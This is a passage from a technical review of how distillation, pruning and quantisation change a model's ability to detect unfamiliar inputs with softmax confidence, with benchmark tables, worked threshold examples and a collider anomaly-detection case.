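| Other texts | Teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
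| YouTube comments | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With only two classes, entropy and MSP rank inputs identically, because both depend only on how far the top probability is above 0.5. The first two rows therefore also hold for MSP. The third is less reliable, because the Yahoo dataset has ten classes. The Dirichlet student's average entropy on it was 2.16, above the two-class maximum of 0.69, so its output must have covered more than two classes. The near-perfect AUROC may reflect the larger number of classes rather than the unfamiliar text.

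The film reviews are an unusual test because they have the same two classes as the Amazon reviews, so a classifier may label them correctly, in which case flagging them is of little use. The teacher's AUROC of 0.40 means it tended to be more confident on the film reviews than on the Amazon reviews it was meant to recognize, so a student could beat that score without detecting film reviews well. A second teacher, which averages over many plausible settings of the model's weights, separated film reviews better, but the detection results cover only the first teacher's students.

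Nemani and colleagues doubt that the improvement came from the teacher, since a student that copied its teacher perfectly could not surpass it. They suggest that it was a side effect of stopping training early or of the Dirichlet output. The second explanation is plausible, because this Dirichlet student calculates its parameters as

αₖ = 1 + log(1 + exp(zₖ))

For the logits (10, 0), softmax gives a top probability of 0.99995. The formula gives Dirichlet parameters of 11.0 and 1.69, so the top probability is only 0.87. Confidence approaches 1 much more slowly with this formula, which leaves more room to rank inputs. The softmax student had the same teacher but reached only 0.45 on film reviews, which also suggests that the output mattered more than the teacher. The study doesn't include a Dirichlet model trained on ordinary labels, which would be needed to test this.

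### Confidence in newer distilled language models

Studies from 2026 mostly test whether a distilled language model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* comes closest to measuring MSP, because it averages the probability of the top option, but it uses that average only to assess calibration. It found that a student model copied its teacher's over-confidence on algebra questions.

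Other work examines the confidence a model states in its answer, which can differ from its softmax probabilities. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's guidance on answers the student generated. This made students more accurate but left them severely over-confident. The paper's explanation is that the teacher sees helpful information during training that the student will not have in use, so the teacher's certainty is the wrong target. It proposes replacing the student's stated confidence with an estimate based on how often the student's own attempts succeed.

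*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that a student model's stated confidence depends strongly on its training target. In one group of difficult questions, the original model was right 14% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 68%. A probe on its hidden layers gave an average estimate of 19%. Average stated confidence was 30% for a student trained on the probe's estimates and 76% for one trained on the original model's stated confidence. The students' confidence also followed their training targets on questions outside the training domain.

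*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a student model acts as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task, its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that its teacher would rarely encounter. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high wherever the teacher could have recovered and the student can't. The survey concludes that whether calibration carries over to smaller student agents remains largely untested.

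### Pruning

Pruning can raise or lower the MSP of an unfamiliar input, depending on which weights it removes. Suppose a network has two features and two classes. The logit for "cat" is the first feature plus 0.2 times the second, and the logit for "dog" is always 0. A familiar cat has features (5, 1), and an unfamiliar input has features (1, 5). Removing the weight of 0.2 leaves the cat's MSP at about 0.99 but lowers the unfamiliar input's MSP from 0.88 to 0.73. If the weight of 0.2 had been in the "dog" logit instead, removing it would have raised the unfamiliar input's MSP from 0.50 to 0.73. Networks often continue to train after pruning, which changes the remaining weights too.

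Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, measured MSP directly. They applied eight pruning methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar images, and repeated each experiment three times. Seven of the methods generally kept the original network's AUROC as they removed more weights. The exception was Edge-popup, which learns which weights to keep without training them.

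The result didn't hold for every network. Some pruned versions of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, were noticeably worse at detecting characters from other alphabets. Ayle and colleagues point out that these characters are black on white, while the digits are white on black.

Another of their experiments shows how much detection depends on which weights are removed. They used Edge-popup to remove half the weights of a trained ResNet-18 without changing the rest. The original network's AUROC on house numbers was 0.903. When they chose the weights for accuracy on noisy images, the AUROC fell to 0.780. When they chose them to give equal probabilities to every class on unfamiliar images, it rose to 0.997. This last method used unfamiliar images, as outlier exposure does, so pruning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

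Pruning can also shrink an ensemble without distilling it into a single network. On CIFAR-10, one AlexNet detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.83, and an ensemble of five had an AUROC of 0.89. After Ayle and colleagues removed 80% of the units in each member, the ensemble's AUROC was still 0.89, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 88.4%. The pruned ensemble used less than half the memory of a single unpruned network but was 3.8 times slower.

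Accuracy on shifted data often suffers more from pruning than these detection results would suggest. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that heavy pruning made image classifiers more sensitive to corrupted and unusually difficult photographs. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT:

| Weights removed | Ordinary pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 59.8% |
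| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% |

Neither study measured how well MSP detects the shifted inputs. Ayle and colleagues' results cover only image networks, so they can't show how well it does this for BERT.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values, which changes the network's calculations, unlike rounding the stored scores. Eight bits allow 256 values, four bits allow 16, and two bits allow 4. If the values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004 at eight bits and 0.067 at four. When that weight multiplies a feature of 5, the error can move a logit by up to 0.02 at eight bits and 0.33 at four. Each logit adds up many such errors, which partly cancel, and errors from earlier layers also change the features.

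In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested quantisation on ten vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. They used 16 quantisation methods and six detection scores, including MSP. With weights and activations stored in 8 bits, the models detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the originals did, and some did slightly better. These results are averages over only the quantisations that the researchers counted as successful, so they don't show how often quantisation fails.

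The models multiply the similarity between an image and a class name by a learned scale to get a logit. Quantisation changes the similarities, so the old scale no longer fits. Also quantising the part that processes the class names, without further training, roughly doubled the calibration error. Adjusting the scale afterwards brought the average error down to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. This adjustment is a form of temperature scaling, so it may improve the ranking of inputs much less than it improves calibration.

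Across all the runs, accuracy and detection correlated at 0.994, much higher than in the comparisons of ordinary image classifiers. Badly damaged models may explain much of this correlation, since they lose both abilities together. Among the successful quantisations, accuracy under shift followed a different pattern from detection, improving on images with artificial noise or blur but falling slightly on sketches and other naturally different images.

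Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA without fine-tuning. Film reviews were the familiar texts.

| Precision | MSP | Energy score | Angle between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.990 |
| 16 bits | 0.893 | 0.331 | 0.987 |
| 8 bits | 0.874 | 0.228 | 0.960 |

MSP lost 0.031 between 32 and 8 bits, about as much as the feature-based score. The energy score was already below 0.5 at full precision, so it tended to rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than familiar ones, and quantisation strengthened that tendency. This is one test of one model on one task, and 8 bits is mild quantisation by current standards.

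In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested stronger compression on three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, but looked at wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs. They asked factual questions and measured confidence in each free-text answer by its length-corrected probability, after calibration. On one set of questions, even mild compression, such as 4-bit storage or removing 30% of the weights, made 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers wrong. The median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

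Confidence did not fall steadily as compression increased. At 2 bits, when the models got almost every answer wrong, confidence fell to nearly zero with two quantisation methods but stayed around 0.4 with a third. Calibration error often fell in such cases because confidence and accuracy were both close to zero. No published study appears to report how well MSP detects unfamiliar text before and after a language model is compressed to 4 bits or fewer.

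## How can a small model's detection be tested and improved?

A fair test compares a distilled student with its teacher and with the same small network trained without a teacher. If the student ranks inputs as well as its teacher but gives them different scores, a new threshold fixes the problem. If its ranking is worse, it needs different training or a different score. Copying features from a broadly trained teacher improved detection with maximum softmax probability (MSP) on average in one study. Copying the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes mainly helped detection with logit scores, and its effect on MSP varied between datasets. Another option is to replace MSP by training a small network to predict a large detector's anomaly score.

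### A minimal test

Accuracy can't show whether a student has kept its teacher's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wang uses the term "retention assumption" for the belief that accuracy can show this. To test detection, researchers need four networks: the teacher, the distilled student, a directly trained student and a student trained with label smoothing.

The three small networks should have the same design, training data, training time and amount of tuning. Temperature scaling of the directly trained student, which Abbasi included, is another useful control and takes almost no extra work.

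Researchers should report results separately for near and far unfamiliar inputs, because an average can hide a loss on whichever kind is rarer in the test. They should also choose settings such as the distillation temperature on one set of unfamiliar inputs and report results on another. Denipitiyage and colleagues chose their settings by FPR95 on the benchmark's validation images, which include unfamiliar ones. This is a legitimate use of validation data, but the controls' settings should be chosen the same way.

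Three scores are enough for a first test: MSP, one logit score such as the energy score, and one feature-space score such as the distance to the nearest training examples. On Abbasi's traffic data, distillation at a temperature of 4 lowered AUROC with MSP but raised it with the Mahalanobis distance, so testing with either score alone would have been misleading.

Several training runs are necessary because chance differences can be large, especially in FPR95. Denipitiyage and colleagues tested three ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. On near inputs, MSP's FPR95 averaged 0.482 with a standard deviation of 0.048, while its AUROC averaged 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.003. An FPR95 gap of 0.04 between one student and one control could easily be chance.

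A detector should also be tested at the threshold the system will use. In *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026) built a small network to pick out unusual particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider's first filter has to discard about 99.75% of collisions, so a detector is useful only if it raises very few false alarms. On one type of unusual collision, heavily compressing the network lowered its AUROC only from 0.907 to 0.894. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged one ordinary collision in 10,000, the compressed version caught 0.62% of the unusual ones, while the original caught 7.52%.

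Researchers should save the logits and features at full precision, not just the scores. They can then calculate other scores later, and rounding won't create ties between confident predictions.

### Reporting what the student loses

Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a short Distillation Loss Statement. The statement names the student's intended use and main measure, the other abilities that matter for that use, and the tests of those abilities. It also lists the losses, including any that nobody measured, and explains why the remaining losses are acceptable. A statement for Abbasi's student distilled from the ensemble at T = 4 might read as follows.

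| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Identifying web services on network probes and flagging unknown ones |
| Main measure | Macro-F1 of 0.790, compared with 0.860 for the teacher |
| Other ability that matters | Detecting unknown services with MSP |
| What the student copied | The teacher's probabilities on familiar traffic |
| Test conditions | Near and far unknown services, over several months |
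| Measured losses | AUROC of 0.794 instead of 0.836 on near unknowns, and 0.829 instead of 0.872 on far ones |
| Unmeasured losses | Detection of services that first appear after training |
| Reason for accepting them | The student is about 230 times faster |

The last entry shows a weakness in the template, which compares the student only with its teacher. The directly trained student is just as fast and detects unknown services better, so the statement should include that student too.

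Wang deliberately sets no universal limit on acceptable losses. A calibration error that hardly matters in a toy classifier could be dangerous in a medical assistant, and a narrow, low-risk system may need only a brief statement. A student can also correct its teacher's faults, so a difference between them isn't always a loss. Several of the image students described earlier detected unfamiliar inputs better than their teachers.

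If a classifier already has a test set, measuring detection requires only some unfamiliar inputs and one run of each network, with no further training.

### Reusing the teacher's threshold

Suppose an engineer replaces a teacher with a student and keeps the old threshold. The classifier has two classes, and the teacher accepts 95% of familiar inputs with an MSP threshold of 0.60. The student ranks inputs in the same order as the teacher, but the gap between its two logits is always half as large. An input that scores 0.60 with the teacher therefore scores 0.55 with the student, and an input must score 0.69 with the teacher to reach 0.60 with the student. If 10% of familiar inputs score between 0.60 and 0.69 with the teacher, the student accepts 85% of familiar inputs, and false alarms triple from 5% to 15%.

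The table adds a student with gaps twice as large as the teacher's and a student that ranks inputs less well. The shares of unfamiliar inputs are invented for the example.

| Network | Threshold | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 95% | 40% |
| Student with half the gaps | 0.60 | 85% | 30% |
| The same student | 0.55 | 95% | 40% |
| Student with twice the gaps | 0.60 | 98% | 52% |
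| The same student | 0.69 | 95% | 40% |
| Student with worse ranking | refitted | 95% | 55% |

With the old threshold, the first student seems better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only because it rejects more inputs of every kind. The second student's error is more dangerous. It accepts more unfamiliar inputs, and because it also raises fewer false alarms, nobody may notice. Distillation can produce such a student. Abbasi's students distilled at T = 4, for example, were more confident than the directly trained one.

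Refitting the threshold restores the teacher's results exactly for both of these students. The engineer sets it to accept 95% of a sample of familiar inputs that the student has not trained on. With 1,000 inputs in the sample, the true acceptance rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The engineer should refit the threshold after quantising or pruning the student, and whenever the familiar inputs change noticeably.

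Refitting the threshold can't help the last student. A higher threshold would reject more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones, so the student would still have a worse trade-off between the two kinds of error. AUROC is useful for telling these cases apart because it doesn't depend on any single threshold.

Wang defines a loss as the difference between teacher and student, averaged over a set of test inputs. The example also shows that the result depends on which difference is measured. The first two students have lost a lot if it is the change in MSP, but nothing if it is the change in decisions after each network gets its own threshold.

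### Changing the settings or the score

The easiest way to improve a student's ranking is to avoid the setting that harmed it. On Abbasi's traffic, students distilled at T = 1, or trained only on the teacher's most likely label, had almost the same AUROC with MSP as the directly trained student. An engineer with some unfamiliar examples for development can try several temperatures and choose one based on both detection and accuracy. If the teacher doesn't make the student more accurate, the engineer can also train the student without it.

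If a student is already trained, changing its detection score takes less computation than retraining it. Logit normalisation, which helped label-smoothed networks reject wrong answers, adds only a few calculations. Feature-space scores can work even when the logits have lost the relevant information, but they take up memory. The Mahalanobis distance usually needs a table with one row and one column for each feature. For a network with 2,048 features, this table holds about 4.2 million numbers and takes up 17 megabytes at 32 bits each, while a network with 128 features needs only 66 kilobytes. Nearest-neighbour detection has to store features from the training examples.

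### Copying features from a broader teacher

Yang et al. propose Teacher-Guided Training for networks trained on one kind of image, such as microscope slides. Such a network tends to discard features that would show that an image came from another source. The method restores these features with the help of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a wide variety of images.

The teacher first converts every training image into a list of features, and the method averages these features for each class. It then removes from each image's features the directions in which the class averages differ. What remains, the residual, describes properties such as style, texture and the way the image was made. During training, a small extra network attached to the student tries to predict this residual from the student's own features. The loss is

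L = CE + λ · (1 − cos(h, r))

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, r is the teacher's residual, h is the prediction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The second term is zero when the two point in the same direction. To make good predictions, the student has to keep features that it would otherwise discard. After training, the engineer removes the teacher and the extra network, so the student runs as fast as before.

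Yang et al. tested this with a ResNet-50 on eight datasets, including tissue samples, satellite pictures, food and yoga poses. The near unfamiliar images came from classes left out of training, roughly a third of each dataset. The far ones came from other sources, such as handwritten digits, scenery and chest X-rays. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, as in OpenOOD. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, before and after the change in training.

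| Score | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |
| Energy score | 52.7% → 41.7% | 73.9% → 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |

With the new training, MSP's FPR95 fell by about 9 points on far images and 6 on near ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.843 on far images and from 0.730 to 0.766 on near ones. But switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary network would reduce FPR95 on far images to 25.6%, much lower than MSP reached with the new training.

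The gains with MSP were also less reliable. On individual datasets, such as clothing, scores based on the logits sometimes got worse. The last layer can ignore the features that the student learns from the residual, so those features may not affect MSP. The results also depended on λ, the strength of the teacher's term. On satellite pictures, MSP's FPR95 for far images was 21% at λ = 0.5, 11% at 1, 24% at 1.5 and 14% at 2. The main results use λ = 1, the best of the four for MSP.

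The teacher's results show why the method removes the class directions. With the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's features, FPR95 was 1.1% on far images but 81.2% on near ones, which was worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. DINOv2 easily recognizes a different kind of image, but without training on the classes it can hardly tell a new tissue from a known one. The student learns the first ability from the teacher and the second from the labels.

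When the student was also a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis distance improved by less than a point on far images. Yang et al. suggest that a teacher of the same type provided little new information. But MSP improved by about 8 points on far images and 7 on near ones, so this explanation doesn't apply to every score.

Running the teacher on every training image requires extra computation. Accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on rocks and 4.8 on food, but fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. The main uncertainty for compression is whether a much smaller student would have room for the extra features, since the ResNet-50 is about as large as the version of DINOv2 that taught it.

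### Copying the ranking of the wrong classes

PL-KD, by Denipitiyage and colleagues, is a self-distillation method, so the student is as large as its teacher. Its loss compares the two networks several times for each image instead of once.

For a photograph of a dog that looks a little like a fox, the teacher might give "dog" a probability of 0.70, "fox" 0.20, "wolf" 0.08 and "car" 0.02. The method draws a random ranking of the classes in which likely classes tend to come first, such as dog, fox, wolf, car. It compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for all four classes, then removes "dog", rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares again. It then removes "fox" as well and repeats the rescaling and comparison. The table shows the result for a student that gives "dog" 0.70 and each of the other classes 0.10.

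| Classes compared | Teacher | Student | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, fox, wolf, car | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.089 |
| Fox, wolf, car | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.295 |
| Wolf, car | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.193 |

Ordinary distillation at a temperature of 1 uses only the first row, so the student's failure to rank the wrong classes gives a loss of 0.089. PL-KD sums the rows, which gives a loss of 0.577. The teacher and student both have an MSP of 0.70 on this image, so the extra loss comes from differences that don't affect MSP here.

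The next table gives FPR95 for near and far unfamiliar images, in that order. LogitGap is the top logit minus the average of the others. The self-distillation row gives the results without the extra comparisons.

| Training | CIFAR-10, LogitGap | CIFAR-10, MSP | ImageNet-200, LogitGap | ImageNet-200, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.613 / 0.417 | 0.482 / 0.317 | 0.552 / 0.326 | 0.548 / 0.354 |
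| Self-distillation | 0.313 / 0.200 | 0.337 / 0.240 | 0.542 / 0.287 | 0.545 / 0.344 |
| PL-KD | 0.301 / 0.191 | 1.000 / 0.475 | 0.516 / 0.291 | 0.522 / 0.288 |

On CIFAR-10, PL-KD with LogitGap reduces FPR95 by about 40% compared with the ordinary network using MSP, and by half compared with the same network using LogitGap, which was a worse score for it than MSP. Nearly all of the 40% reduction comes from ordinary self-distillation, and the ranking terms add only about 0.01.

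Denipitiyage and colleagues report MSP only in an appendix, not in their main results. On CIFAR-10, PL-KD raised MSP's FPR95 on near images to 100%, the worst possible value, yet AUROC fell only from 0.880 to 0.876. Tied scores probably explain the discrepancy. The figures appear to follow the benchmark's convention, in which the threshold has to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. If more than 5% of those images have an MSP of exactly 1, the only threshold that catches enough of them also flags every familiar image.

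PL-KD makes such ties likely by producing large logits. The highest logit for familiar CIFAR-10 images was about 30 after PL-KD, compared with 9 after ordinary training. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to 1 once the top logit exceeds the others by more than about 17. The temperatures probably contribute, because the best CIFAR-10 setting used 1 for the teacher and 9 for the student. Training with those temperatures pushes the student's logit gaps to become up to nine times as large as the teacher's. Defensive distillation caused saturation in much the same way. Dividing the student's logits by 9 before softmax should separate most of the tied scores.

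PL-KD improved MSP on ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet. AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.843 on near images and from 0.901 to 0.921 on far ones. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by about 0.01 on both near and far images. Self-distillation without the ranking terms was safer for MSP. It raised AUROC by about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and changed it by less than 0.01 on the other two datasets.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also offer a theory of why distillation can help. In a simplified linear model, an unfamiliar image has some features peculiar to one class, such as dogs, but lacks the features that class shares with related ones, such as wolves. The network then tends to rank the wrong classes in the opposite order from its ranking for a real dog, and self-distillation makes this difference easier to detect. But in the same model, to a first approximation, self-distillation doesn't change how well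 the gap between the top logit and any other logit separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The theory therefore supports detectors that use the ranking, but it doesn't explain the large improvement in LogitGap or predict one for MSP.

The method adds no computation when the network is in use, but it requires training two networks and tuning two temperatures and a weight. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 86.4% to 87.5% on ImageNet-200. If suitable outliers are available, training on them may be more effective. Doing so reduced LogitGap's FPR95 on images close to CIFAR-10 to 0.201, and adding PL-KD lowered it only to 0.191.

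### Copying an anomaly score

Abson and colleagues train the student to output an anomaly score directly, so unfamiliarity doesn't have to be inferred from class probabilities. Their teacher is a normalising flow, a network that transforms complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps. This reversibility lets the network calculate exactly how probable each collision is under the distribution it has learned. They trained it on 2.8 million simulated ordinary collisions, and it gives improbable collisions a high anomaly score.

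The teacher has about 2.6 million parameters, too many for a filter that must decide within about a microsecond. The student has two hidden layers of 64 units and 7,937 parameters, about 325 times fewer. It learns to predict the teacher's score on ordinary collisions, after a change of scale:

s = −log₁₀(share of ordinary collisions that are at least as unusual)

A collision in the most unusual 1% gets a target of 2 or more, and one in the most unusual 0.01% gets 4 or more. This scale spreads out the rare, extreme scores, where the threshold will be. The student is not trained on any of the new types of particle decay it is supposed to find.

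On four such types, the student's AUROC was within about 0.001 of the teacher's, which ranged from 0.740 to 0.908. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and found no advantage in training the student on the same collisions as the teacher. Storing the student's weights and activations in 8 bits changed AUROC by at most 0.0006. The resulting circuit takes about 52 nanoseconds per collision.

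The student matched the teacher slightly less closely at strict thresholds. For the type with the highest AUROC, the teacher detected 40.5% of the unusual collisions and the student detected 37.0% when each wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones.

The student has no directly trained version to compare it with, because a network this small would need another way to learn an anomaly score. The closest comparison is with two earlier flow-based detectors, which have about a quarter as many parameters and learn without a teacher. The faster one had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.84 on the four types, compared with 0.74 to 0.91 for the student. Abson and colleagues also trained larger networks of that earlier kind and saw no comparable improvement, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the student's advantage. The teacher's design may explain part of it. The CMS experiment at the collider already deployed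 a small network distilled from a different kind of anomaly detector in 2023.

This student has no classes and therefore no MSP. A small classifier could have an additional output that predicts its teacher's anomaly score, such as Mahalanobis distance, which would add a few weights. But the classifier would learn that score only on familiar inputs, and its predictions might be wrong on unfamiliar ones, as were those of some students that Vadera and colleagues trained to predict an ensemble's uncertainty.
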